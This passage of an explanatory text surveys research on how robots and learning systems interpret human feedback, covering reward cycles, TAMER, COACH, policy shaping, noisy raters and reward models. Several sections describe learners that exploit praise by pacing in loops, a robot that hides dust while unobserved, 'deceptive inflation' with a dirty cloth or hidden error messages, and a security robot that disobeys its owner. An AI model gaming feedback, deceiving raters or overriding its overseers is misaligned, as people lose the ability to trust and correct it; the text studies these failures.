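| A quantity to maximise | Loading the dishwasher earns 1, and more is better | Lowers the value of the job, so the robot may drop it |
| A verdict on the last action | Loading the dishwasher was right | Nothing, if silence counts as no verdict |
| A comparison with current behaviour | Loading was better than what the robot usually does | Nothing, because no change is needed |
| Evidence to interpret | Perhaps that loading was right, perhaps only that she wanted to be encouraging | Depends on whether she usually goes quiet when she is satisfied |

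Reinforcement learning normally treats feedback as a reward to maximise, which works badly in the silent month. With the update rule and learning rate from Sophie's Kitchen, the estimated value of a job that leads to no later rewards falls from 1 to 0.7 after one silent evening and to about 0.03 after ten.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people treat praise as more than a reward to collect, and that feedback from other people works best as information about the value of an action. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student called Allen for writing in short, clear sentences. Allen does not care for them at first, but he keeps writing them after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work. If praise were only a reward to him, he would drop the habit once the praise stopped, as a forager abandons a path that no longer leads to honey.

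### A learner that collects praise

Maximising reward can also go wrong while the owner is still giving feedback. Suppose a robot dog has to walk from a gate, S, across two paving stones, A and B, and into the house. Its owner gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. Entering the house ends the lesson, and the discount factor is 0.9.

From A, the dog can finish in two steps, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. It can also step forward to B, step back to A and start again. Each round trip is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The next trip begins two steps later, so it counts 0.81 times as much, and repeating the trip forever gives a return of 0.55 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.89. A dog that maximises its return will therefore pace between A and B and never enter the house, even though every press was a fair comment on the step it followed.

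The owner can break this cycle by punishing backward steps more. With a penalty of p, pacing is worth (1 − 0.9p) / 0.19, which falls to 1.9, the value of going inside, when p is 0.71. Above that penalty, the dog goes inside. The loop still has a net gain until p reaches about 1.11, so a net gain alone does not guarantee that a maximiser gets stuck. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues call any loop with a net gain a positive reward cycle in the main text, but their proof that such loops trap a maximiser uses the stricter condition that the loop is worth more than finishing.

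The owner could also stop rewarding the steps along the way and press plus only when the dog enters the house. That removes the cycle, but the dog then has to find the house before it learns anything.

### How people taught a virtual dog

Ho and colleagues used a similar path to find out what kind of learner people think they are teaching. People who expect the learner to maximise reward should avoid creating cycles, while those who use rewards to say "right" and "wrong" may create them without noticing.

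The researchers recruited 40 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and excluded one because of a technical fault. Each person watched 24 different dogs take one step each in a garden of nine tiles. The dogs were supposed to learn a path from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right, keeping off four garden tiles. After each step, the person moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

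To tell whether a loop's feedback was positive overall, the researchers needed to know how teachers thought a dog would weigh a scolding against praise. They asked each teacher whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of scolding and praise to no feedback. For example, 32 of the 39 thought it would prefer two scoldings followed by three praises. A loop through the garden counted as a positive reward cycle only if the teacher's answers implied that the dog would enjoy it. Pacing along the path counted if the teacher had rewarded the steps in both directions.

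By this measure, 36 of the 39 teachers produced at least one positive reward cycle. The result did not depend on mixing treats and shocks with words. In a follow-up with 80 people, 36 of the 40 who used a scale of physical rewards and punishments produced cycles, as did 35 of the 40 who used a scale of praise and scolding.

However, the teachers meant different things by a reward. The researchers grouped them by their pattern of feedback and found two large clusters. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto a permissible tile, so a dog walking the wrong way along the path still earned praise. The other eight fell into smaller groups.

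Neither of the researchers' two hypotheses had predicted the cluster of 16. The researchers suggest that these teachers may have been teaching an intermediate goal, "stay on the path", before teaching the whole route. Alternatively, the teachers may have assumed that the dog already distinguished path tiles from garden tiles, and tried to use that. Most had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when they described what the dog should learn.

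"Stay on the path" is a partial goal, because a dog that pursued nothing else would never go indoors. Teachers with this goal use a plus to mean "this tile is allowed", while the other large group uses it to mean "this was the correct step", even though both groups had the same instructions and the same slider. A designer who applies either reading to every plus will misread one of the groups.

Judging single steps by unfamiliar dogs is an odd way to teach, so the next experiments followed one dog over several "game days". The researchers had programmed it to improve no matter what the teacher did. After two perfect days, the dog walked a long loop up the path and back through the garden, and earned an average of +0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the same loop earned +0.19, which could be due to chance. Teachers had reduced their rewards for the correct steps, but not to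 zero.

### Whether teachers adapt to a reward maximiser

The dogs in these experiments never exploited anyone's rewards, so the teachers had no reason to change. In Experiment 3, Ho and colleagues had people teach learners that did respond to feedback. The experiment had three versions with 180 people each. Two used dogs, one with occasional random steps and one without, and the third used a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

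The researchers assigned each teacher one of six algorithms. Four maximised reward. The other two treated feedback as a signal of which action the teacher wanted in each place, and updated the probability of every possible route. For these two, a reward of +1 multiplied the odds that the step was correct by about 7.4, and milder praise of +0.5 multiplied them by about 2.7. Giving no feedback left the odds unchanged. These two algorithms gain nothing by going round in circles, because they do not add up rewards.

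A simulated teacher that rewarded reaching the house by the path and punished wrong steps could train all six learners, so all of them were capable of learning the task. Human teachers kept every kind of learner on the path, but they were much better at getting the signal readers to complete the task. The maximisers tended to stay outside the house, where they kept receiving praise.

The teachers could have fixed this by giving smaller rewards for the early steps, but they did not cut those rewards more for maximisers than for signal readers in any of the three versions. In the first version, they gave slightly larger rewards to maximisers that planned with a map of the garden than to those that learned by trial and error, even though the planners were better at exploiting the rewards. The teachers also had less success with the planners in both dog versions.

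This is strong evidence that people do not naturally design rewards for a learner that maximises reward, but weaker evidence that they could never learn to. The lessons lasted ten game days of at most ten steps, nobody explained how the learner worked, and the researchers chose a task in which the two ways of teaching lead to different results. The two ways would give the same result for a robot that only has to choose between two cloths.

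### Learners that look less far ahead

If teachers will not change their rewards, the designer can change how the learner uses them, most simply by making it value future rewards less. In the path example, a dog with a discount factor below about 0.82 will enter the house, because later praise no longer makes up for the backward step.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that researchers had for years been discounting future human reward heavily without identifying the pattern. The discount factor is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward function, but systems that learned from people had often used lower values, such as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie's Kitchen. One system used 0.99 with time steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value.

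TAMER, which the same two researchers introduced in 2009, uses a discount factor of zero. It learns to predict the reward a person would give for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Because people take time to react, it spreads each reward over several recent actions, weighted by how likely the person was to be reacting to each one. In effect, it treats a plus as a judgment of what the learner has just done.

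Knox and Stone tested the effect of the discount factor by asking people to train a simulated robot in a 30-square maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Performance was best at low discount factors and fell sharply as the factor approached 1. Of the trainers, 86.6% created the same kind of cycle, which the researchers call a positive circuit. Among the far-sighted learners, those that performed well had received the most negative reward. Some trainers may have found a way to teach a maximiser, or they may simply have been stricter from the start.

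A learner that optimizes only for the next reward can learn which way to turn at each square, but not that the turns are meant to reach the goal. If someone blocks the usual route, it has no incentive to find another. The teacher has to correct every step, which is a lot of work for the owner of a household robot.

Knox and Stone therefore tried making the task continuous, so that reaching the goal sent the learner back to the start instead of ending the lesson. Reaching the goal then no longer stopped the praise. With this change, performance was generally high at every discount factor below 1, and a learner with a factor of 0.99 succeeded. They also found evidence that far-sighted learners learned where the goal was, and so coped better when the maze changed.

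The next table applies these remedies to the robot dog. Each row makes one change to the original example, except the last, which makes two.

| Change | Return from A for going inside | Return from A for pacing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Penalty for stepping back raised to 0.8 | 1.90 | 1.47 |
| Discount factor lowered to 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| Entering the house leads back to the gate | 10.00 | 2.89 |
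| +1 for every step on the path, in either direction | 1.90 | 10.00 |
| +1 in either direction, and the house leads back to the gate | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The last two rows describe a teacher like the 16 who rewarded any permissible tile. Restarting the task gives the dog no reason to prefer the house to pacing. Lowering the discount factor does not help either, because even at zero, a step back from B earns the same +1 as a step into the house. A remedy designed for one kind of teacher can fail with another, even if both use the buttons sensibly.

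In a large task, the learner cannot work out the best plan for every situation, so it mostly updates its estimates for situations near its current one. Knox and Stone found that these local updates brought back the problems with generous praise, even in continuing tasks.

### Praise as a comparison with current behaviour

COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, reads feedback as a judgment relative to what the learner currently does. The measure behind it is called the advantage of an action:

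advantage = value of the action − average value of what the learner would do in that situation

Suppose scrubbing a greasy pan is worth 5 and rinsing it is worth 2. A robot that scrubs 20% of the time and rinses 80% of the time gets an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, so scrubbing has an advantage of +2.4 and rinsing −0.6. Once the robot scrubs 90% of the time, its average is 4.7, and the advantages become +0.3 for scrubbing and −2.7 for rinsing. The owner values each action the same as before, but she now gives a small plus for scrubbing and a large minus for rinsing.

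COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the feedback's strength. When feedback stops, behaviour stays the same, so COACH handles the silent month well. This reading of feedback could also explain why Cobot's users gave less of it once Cobot did what they liked.

The experiments with improving dogs only partly support the advantage reading. As it predicts, teachers gave smaller rewards as the dog got better. But a dog that always takes the correct step is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of that step is zero, and after seven perfect days the teachers still gave about 0.43 for the early steps on a scale with a maximum of 1. Their praise evidently contained something besides a comparison, perhaps encouragement or a reminder that the step was still right. Some people do not compare at all, like those in Hilpert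 and colleagues' video study who judged the robot by the demands of the task.

### What silence means

*Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin and colleagues, treats silence as a clue whose meaning depends on the teacher. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism for learners*, summarise that paper's model of a teacher in three numbers: the rate at which the teacher misjudges whether an action was correct, the probability of positive feedback after an action that seems correct, and the probability of negative feedback after one that seems wrong.

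The first number is zero for now. If an owner presses plus after 30% of correct actions and minus after 80% of wrong ones, she is silent after 70% of correct actions and 20% of wrong ones. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that an action was right, her silence raises it to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. Her husband presses plus after 80% of correct actions and minus after 30% of wrong ones, so his silence lowers the probability from 50% to about 22%.

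A learner that codes silence as zero discards this information for both of them. To use silence as feedback, a learner must first learn each person's habits, and it needs evidence that the person was watching. If the owner has left the room, her silence provides no information about the pans.

### Treating the reading itself as a guess

In every remedy so far, the designer decides what the feedback means before the learner interacts with the teacher. Cederborg and Oudeyer propose that the learner instead keep several interpretations and test them. They call each one an interpretation hypothesis, a guess about how a signal relates to what the teacher wants. In their view, an ordinary learning algorithm is already an interpretation hypothesis, but nobody has written it down and the learner can't revise it.

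In one example, a teacher rates a robot's actions with a plus button and a minus button, but the robot has no information about what she compares each action with. She might compare it with the best possible action, the best she has seen, the last two actions or the last seven. Each hypothesis gives the same press a different meaning. Each also predicts different future presses, so it can be tested against them.

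The robot can run the test by repeating a job. Suppose it cleans the hob equally well three times, and the owner presses plus only the first time. If she grades each job by a fixed standard and presses plus for 80% of good ones, the probability of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. If she rewards only improvement, with an 80% chance of a plus for the first job and a 90% chance of silence for each repeat, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. If the robot initially considered both explanations equally likely, it should now be about 95% confident that she rewards only improvement.

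That confidence depends on which hypotheses the designer included. An owner who grades by a fixed standard but stops pressing once she is satisfied would produce much the same pattern, as would one who had lost interest. More repetitions would not distinguish between these explanations. Cederborg and Oudeyer accept that some combinations of goal and reading predict exactly the same feedback while recommending different behaviour. The learner can then weigh them only by their initial plausibility.

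### Using one signal to interpret another

A second source of information can sometimes break the tie. Cederborg and Oudeyer treat button presses, demonstrations, spoken comments, facial expressions and glances as members of one class, because each gives partial and ambiguous evidence about what the teacher wants. The learner updates its beliefs about the goal and about the reading together:

P(goal and reading, given the feedback) ∝ P(goal) × P(reading) × P(feedback, given that goal and reading)

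The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the robot does not know whether the owner wants her pans scrubbed or soaked, or whether her plus means approval or encouragement. It soaks them, and she presses plus. Assume that someone who uses the button for approval presses plus 90% of the time after the right action and 10% after the wrong one, while someone who uses it for encouragement presses plus 20% of the time after the right action and 80% after the wrong one. Assume also that the four combinations of goal and meaning start out equally likely.

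| What she wants | What plus means | Probability after the plus | Probability after she also scrubs a pan herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soaking | Approval | 45% | 10% |
| Soaking | Encouragement | 10% | 2% |
| Scrubbing | Approval | 5% | 10% |
| Scrubbing | Encouragement | 40% | 78% |

After the plus alone, the robot assigns only a 55% probability to soaking being right, so it has learned almost nothing about how the owner wants the pans cleaned. Then she scrubs one herself. If her demonstrations show what she wants 90% of the time, the probability that she wants scrubbing rises to 88%. The probability that her plus was encouragement also rises, from 50% to 80%, and the robot can use that to interpret her next plus for a different job.

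Once a robot knows a task well, it can use the same method to search its old records for signs that accompanied good or bad work, such as a frown or a tone of voice. Cederborg and Oudeyer also describe a teacher who switches between several ways of using the same button. She might judge the latest job against recent ones, give the strongest possible minus for a broken window, or press plus because the robot has failed repeatedly and looks sad. The robot learns nothing useful about the task from that last plus, but if it recognises the plus for what it is, it can ignore it.

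Their article is theoretical, and its algorithms are sketches. They cite earlier experiments in which a learner worked out the task and the meaning of a teacher's words at the same time, and later ones that did the same with recordings of brain activity. Those learners had far fewer possibilities to consider than a kitchen would present. The exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of goals and interpretations grows, and the learner needs at least one signal that it already understands fairly well.

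### When the person is not teaching

A richer reading can also go wrong by finding a message the person did not intend. Suppose the owner cleans the kitchen while the robot watches, and she skips the hob because she has a bus to catch. If the robot assumes she is giving a lesson, it will wrongly infer that the hob does not matter.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan made the comparison that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, and found that wrongly assuming a person is teaching was the worse mistake. They call a learner literal if it takes behaviour at face value, and pedagogic if it expects the behaviour to be a lesson. Their result holds when the person and the learner want the same outcome.

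The proof takes two steps:

1. A literal learner does at least as well with someone who is teaching as with someone who is not, because the teacher chooses whatever will help that learner most.
2. With someone who is not teaching, a literal learner does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because its assumption is correct.

So a literal learner paired with someone who is teaching does at least as well as a pedagogic learner paired with someone who is only doing her work.

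An owner has no reason to press plus except to affect the robot, so it is reasonable to assume that she means something by it. It is riskier to assume that she also means something by the way she wipes a table, since that is ordinary housework. This caution about housework is consistent with the virtual dog results, where people clearly were teaching and the learners that treated rewards as messages did best.

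The guarantee also depends on the teacher knowing how to help a literal learner, because the first step of the proof can fail if the teacher is wrong about how the learner works. The people who trained the reward-maximising dogs did not know how to help them, and kept giving rewards that misled them. The theorem therefore gives a designer a reason to start with a simple reading, but does not show that maximising the button presses is safe.

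### What the owner would want if she knew

A learner that revises how it interprets feedback needs some standard for whether a new interpretation is better. The total of the presses cannot be that standard, since the learner is trying to find out what the presses mean. Cederborg and Oudeyer reach their answer by starting with a simplified world and removing the simplifications in seven stages. At first, the teacher sees everything and has a fixed function that scores every action. Later, she can overlook things, and the learner no longer knows how she gives feedback. In the last stage, they drop the assumption that she has any such function in her head.

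They replace it with her *informed preferences*, which are what she would want the learner to do if she knew and understood everything she considers relevant. A fact is relevant if she would take it into account once she knew it. Suppose a robot sweeps dust under a rug and the owner, who has not noticed, is pleased. If she wanted a clean flat, the hidden dust is relevant and the robot has failed, but if she only wanted the flat to look presentable before her guests arrived, the robot may have done exactly what she wanted.

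How a robot should behave depends on whether it treats feedback as a reward to maximise or as evidence of what its owner prefers. If it maximises praise, it should sweep the dust under the rug while she is out of the room, because she might press minus if she saw. It should wait until she is watching if it is trying to learn her preferences, because her reaction will show which goal she has. A robot that maximises praise may even gain by learning slowly, if its teacher stops pressing plus once it has mastered the job.

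Informed preferences also fit a person with several partial goals better than a single reward function does. Cederborg and Oudeyer define them as a ranking of the actions available in one situation, so the owner can prefer scrubbing on one evening and quiet on the next. The definition assumes that full information would produce a ranking, but the owner might know everything about the pans and the sleeping child and still be torn between scrubbing and quiet.

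A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. The informed owner does not exist and cannot be asked, and no number in the log is guaranteed to measure success. Cederborg and Oudeyer acknowledge this but argue that simpler measures only hide the problem. A robot scored on minimising dust could get a perfect score by burning the building down, and someone would still have to decide that dust was the wrong thing to measure.

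That is a good argument against trusting a simple score. But if people can check a score, they have the advantage of being able to discover that it is wrong. A robot that acts on its own estimate of what its owner would want could be badly mistaken and still explain away every minus she gives it.

In one of their own examples, Steve buys a security robot to film Bill, whom he expects to break in. A masked burglar arrives who is far too tall to be Bill, and the robot hides. Steve, watching remotely, orders it forward to film Bill's face and sends a large negative score. The robot knows that the burglar would probably steal it, and that Steve would want it to stay hidden if he knew this was not Bill. Judged by Steve's informed preferences, the robot may be right to disobey. The danger is that a robot that had misjudged the burglar's height would disobey just as confidently.

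A designer can still test part of the idea by supplying one missing fact at a time. In the pilot, the owner watches a clear recording and says which presses she would take back. Any press she takes back did not reflect her informed preferences, but keeping a press is weaker evidence that it did, because another fact that nobody thought to show her might have changed her mind.

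## Allowing for mistakes in the feedback

The owner can take back a mistaken plus only if she discovers the mistake, and she won't watch a recording of every job. A learner therefore has to allow for mistakes that nobody has pointed out. To separate this problem from the question of how many goals she has, suppose for now that she wants one thing, a clean and hygienic kitchen, and that she presses plus for "right" and minus for "wrong".

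### Four kinds of mistake

| Mistake | Example | Her answers if the robot repeats the job |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | She presses the wrong button | Usually correct |
| Close call | She judges two almost equally clean hobs | Split nearly evenly |
| Systematic error | She cannot see that the cloth was dirty, or believes that bleach is good for wood | Wrong in the same way every time |
| Inexperience | She has just bought a glass hob and does not yet know that scourers scratch it | Wrong at first, then correct |

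Real teachers make several kinds of mistakes. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues mention people who accidentally pressed the wrong button, looked away from the screen or judged actions they only imagined the learner would take next.

Many comparisons are also close. *PEARL* (2026) describes a reward model for tutoring programs and compares its choices with those of experienced teachers on 300 pairs of dialogues. Their choices matched on 94.3% of the pairs where one dialogue was clearly better, but on only 69.3% of the close ones. Some of the mismatches come from the model's errors, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often teachers err.

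The Boltzmann formula suits mistakes people make when two options are almost equally good, but not slips of the finger, which are just as likely when one option is far better. A constant error rate describes slips more accurately and leads to a simple rule for weighing contradictory feedback.

### The policy-shaping rule

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treat each plus or minus as a label on an action rather than as a reward. Their algorithm, Advise, needs one number about the teacher, her consistency C, which is the probability that a label she gives is correct.

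Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that scrubbing a certain pan is right, so the odds are 1 to 1. If scrubbing is right, a plus has probability C. If it is wrong, a plus has probability 1 − C. By Bayes' rule, each plus multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each minus divides them by the same amount. If d is the number of pluses minus the number of minuses, the odds end up at (C/(1 − C))^d. Turning the odds back into a probability gives the rule:

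P(the action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

| Consistency | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.98 | more than 0.999 |
| C = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| C = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | less than 0.001 |

At C = 0.5, the teacher's feedback is no more informative than a coin toss. A teacher with C = 0.3 is wrong more often than right, so three pluses from her are strong evidence against the action. Her feedback is as informative as that of a teacher with C = 0.7, provided the learner reverses it.

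The rule depends only on the difference between the number of pluses and minuses, so ten pluses and seven minuses count the same as three pluses and no minuses. But a teacher with C = 0.8 who judged a correct action 17 times would give it ten or fewer pluses only about 4% of the time. A designer who sees such a mixed record should question the value of C before trusting the 0.98.

Advise combines the feedback with the learner's own experience by multiplying the probabilities from each and rescaling them. Suppose the robot's experience favours rinsing the pan over scrubbing it by 80% to 20%, and the owner, with C = 0.8, has given scrubbing three pluses. Griffith and colleagues assume that only one action is right in each situation, so praise for scrubbing also counts against rinsing, and the robot should scrub with probability 0.94. If both actions might be right, the pluses give no information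 about rinsing, and the probability of scrubbing is only 0.33. The action the robot favours therefore depends on whether more than one action can be right, even when the owner's feedback and accuracy stay the same.

Using a single C also means assuming that she recognises good and bad actions equally well. Sahni and colleagues use separate rates for correct and wrong actions. A correct action gets a plus with probability 0.7 and a minus with probability 0.3, while a wrong action gets a plus with probability 0.2 and a minus with probability 0.6. A plus then multiplies the odds that the action was correct by 3.5, but a minus only halves them, so one of each raises the robot's confidence from 50% to 64% instead of cancelling out.

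Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher that gave wrong labels at a fixed rate. When every label was right, Advise did much better than methods that convert feedback into rewards or bonuses. When only 55% were right, those methods sometimes did worse than a learner with no feedback, while Advise did about as well as that learner or better. When the teacher gave feedback on half of the actions and 80% of it was right, Advise did best in Frogger but not in Pac-Man.

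The researchers also tested Advise with wrong values of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made Advise ignore most of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but it is risky when feedback is rare, because one mistaken plus is then enough to make the learner certain that the action is right.

### Why more feedback does not always help

Random mistakes cancel out in the long run. If each label is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 labels and 98% with 101.

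Systematic mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose the owner judges 100 kinds of job and is always right about 80 of them but always wrong about the other 20, including wiping the worktop with a dirty cloth. Her overall accuracy is 80%, so a designer who sets C = 0.8 has the correct figure. Yet after she gives the dirty cloth three pluses, the robot calculates a 98% probability that using it is right. After ten pluses, it calculates a less than one in a million chance that using the cloth is wrong.

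Treating the labels as independent is a problem because someone who misjudges an action in a given situation once may well misjudge it there again. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) acknowledge this in a footnote in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*.

Correcting for the average error rate does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier work on how a designer who knows the error rates can adjust noisy rewards so that they are right on average. If 20% of labels are wrong, the designer can replace +1 and −1 with +1.67 and −1.67. A correct action then earns the right reward on average, 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 1.67 = 1. But if the mistakes all fall on the same jobs, the dirty cloth now earns +1.67 every time instead of +1, so the correction makes the error larger.

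### Estimating how reliable the feedback is

A learner can do better by working out where the mistakes are likely to be. One way is to learn how a particular person's feedback changes as an action gets further from what she wants. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, assume that the probability of positive feedback is highest for her favourite action and falls along a bell curve, while the probability of negative feedback rises. The remaining probability is that she gives no feedback. Their algorithm, ABLUF, estimates her favourite action and the width of the curve together.

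If someone praises her favourite lamp setting 90% of the time and the curve has a width of one setting, she will praise the next setting up 55% of the time and the one after that 12% of the time. One plus is therefore weak evidence of which of two neighbouring settings she prefers, but it makes a distant setting unlikely to be her favourite.

He and colleagues invited 40 students into a room with a lamp that had ten brightness levels. The system had to learn which level each student liked for reading, watching videos and talking. The table shows averages for each activity. Discomfort is the sum of the squared distances between the levels the system tried and the one the student settled on.

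| Method | Steps needed | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 5.96 | 13.33 |
| Students set the level themselves | 7.85 | 17.75 |
| Algorithm that expects praise only for the best level | 8.21 | 23.22 |
| Standard trial-and-error method that treats feedback as a reward | 14.72 | 40.48 |

ABLUF's lead was statistically significant, and it even took fewer steps than letting people choose for themselves. People choosing for themselves tended to overshoot, going from too bright to very dark, and then had to compare similar brightness levels. ABLUF also did best in an experiment in which 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats.

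The researchers then tested ABLUF on simulated teachers who did not follow the bell curve. It still did best, but the test did not include anyone like the owner with the dirty cloth. The teachers' habits were random, except that the best action always had the highest probability of a plus and the lowest probability of a minus.

Another approach is to estimate trust separately for each action in each situation. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), give the example of a teacher who does not understand how far a robot's arm can bend. Her advice is good in most positions but bad near the limits of the joints. Their algorithm, REPaIR, compares feedback with a separate reward function that the designer knows to be correct:

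1. For each action in each situation, it records the highest total reward of any attempt that included the action.
2. It rescales this total so that the worst on record is 0 and the best is 1. That number is its trust in a plus, and 1 minus that number is its trust in a minus.
3. It keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest.

Suppose the totals run from −10 to 90, and the teacher gives a minus to an action in an attempt worth 90. Trust in that minus is 0, so REPaIR turns it into a plus.

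Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested this on a simulated sorting task, varying the share of situations in which the feedback was correct. When the feedback was correct in 40% of situations, policy shaping with REPaIR beat policy shaping alone at all ten trust settings they tried. When all the feedback was correct, REPaIR made two other algorithms worse at half or more of their settings. The researchers also ran a test with a real robot arm, but the feedback came from an object detector that failed to detect a cup whenever the gripper blocked it. The differences in that test could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.44).

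REPaIR's main weakness for a household robot is that it needs a correct reward function. This requirement is reasonable when the designer can easily recognise success, such as a cup in the gripper, and wants feedback only to speed up learning. REPaIR does not help when people give feedback because nobody can write down the reward function.

### Comparing several teachers

With more than one teacher, a learner can look for teachers who disagree with the rest. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) give each teacher a trust value that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. The value becomes positive for a reliable teacher, moves towards zero for one who answers at random, and turns negative for one who is consistently wrong. The learner can then reverse the consistently wrong teacher's answers instead of discarding them.

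But the learner can't tell from the answers alone who is reliable. If scrubbing is worth 2 more than rinsing and a teacher's trust is 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that she will choose scrubbing. It gives the same chance if rinsing is worth 2 more and her trust is −1. Reversing the reward and everyone's trust together changes nothing that the learner can observe. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that most teachers are reliable. When this held, their method found the right direction in about 99% of tests, all with synthetic teachers.

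The assumption fails when people share a false belief. If three members of a family think bleach is good for a wooden worktop and the fourth knows it isn't, the method will tend to reverse the fourth person's correct answers.

Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates both each rater's reliability and which answer is truly better. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability depend on context, so a rater can be trustworthy about cooking but careless about law. Liu and colleagues list as an open question what a designer can determine from sparse, noisy and conflicting comparisons. *CleanRM* adds a few labels known to be correct so that it doesn't rely on agreement alone. In the kitchen, those could be the presses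 the owner has checked against a clear recording.

### Thumbs up or marks out of ten

The rating scale also affects how consistent people seem. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. Nobody told the workers that the last 100 clips were the same as the first 100.

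People who rated clips as good or bad gave the same clip the same rating 76.3% of the time. Those who used numbers repeated their exact score only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. Even with a generous two-point margin, someone who picked numbers evenly at random would match only about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who chose between good and bad at random.

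A designer can use these repeat ratings to estimate C. Two labels for the same clip agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, this has probability C² + (1 − C)², so an agreement rate of 76.3% implies a C of about 0.86. Repeat ratings reveal slips and close calls, but they miss systematic errors. A person who makes the same mistake twice still agrees with herself, so her accuracy may be lower than this estimate.

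Ratings also drifted between the two halves. Of the 90 workers, 74 noticeably changed their average rating, and 48 of them became more generous. The pattern of ratings changed by a statistically significant amount for 27 of the 45 people using numbers and 15 of the 45 using "good" and "bad". People also differed more from one another when they used numbers. A typical person's ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the others who used numbers, compared with 58% for "good" and "bad".

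Numerical scores can still be worth collecting because they can show how strongly someone feels. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY that sorts a person's scores into a low group and a high group, and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one of them. They trained a separate model on each person's ratings and ran it ten times on the real robot. On a scale from −50 to 14, models trained on filtered scores did 4.22 points better on average than those trained on ratings of "good" or "bad", and 5.12 points better than those trained on unfiltered scores. People took about half an hour with either type of rating. The study used a single easy task, so the result may not hold for tasks where the low and high groups are harder to separate.

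### Raters who see only part of what happened

The dirty cloth is an example of a more general problem, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the person has a single, fixed reward function and chooses according to the Boltzmann formula. The only change is that she does not see everything, so she judges each recording by what she believes happened.

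Suppose a properly cleaned worktop is worth 5 to the owner and a contaminated one −5. The only cloth within reach is dirty. The robot can use it at once or fetch a clean one, but the extra wait lowers the value to her by 2. When she sees a shining worktop after a short wait, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the cloth was clean. She therefore values the quick cleaning at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, although its true value is −5. She correctly values the slower cleaning at 5 − 2 = 3. A reward model trained on her comparisons will give a higher reward for using the dirty cloth.

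Lang and colleagues prove that this happens even with unlimited comparisons. If what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, standard RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to her. When that differs from the behaviour that really is best, the resulting policy must have at least one of two faults:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy looks better partly because it makes the rater overestimate the result by more. The robot with the dirty cloth does this.
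- **Overjustification.** The policy gives up something of real value so that the rater does not underestimate it. A robot that stops to hold every clean cloth up to the camera would do this.

The owner can prevent the first fault by being more suspicious. If she thought there was more than a 20% chance that the cloth was dirty, quick cleaning would look worth less than 3, and the robot would fetch a clean one. Lang and colleagues found similar thresholds in a simulated example in which a program installs software and can hide error messages from its user. But too much suspicion causes other problems. In another example, a user doubted that a silent installation had worked, so the program produced long logs she did not want to read.

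A designer who knows what the rater saw and believed can try to correct for it. Sometimes this recovers the true returns, apart from a constant. In other cases, the rater's answers fit several reward functions. In the worktop example, the designer can learn from them only that 0.9 times the value of the clean cloth plus 0.1 times the value of the dirty one equals 4. Values of 5 and −5 fit, but so do 4 and 4, which would make the dirty cloth perfectly acceptable. More ratings from the same viewpoint cannot show which pair is correct.

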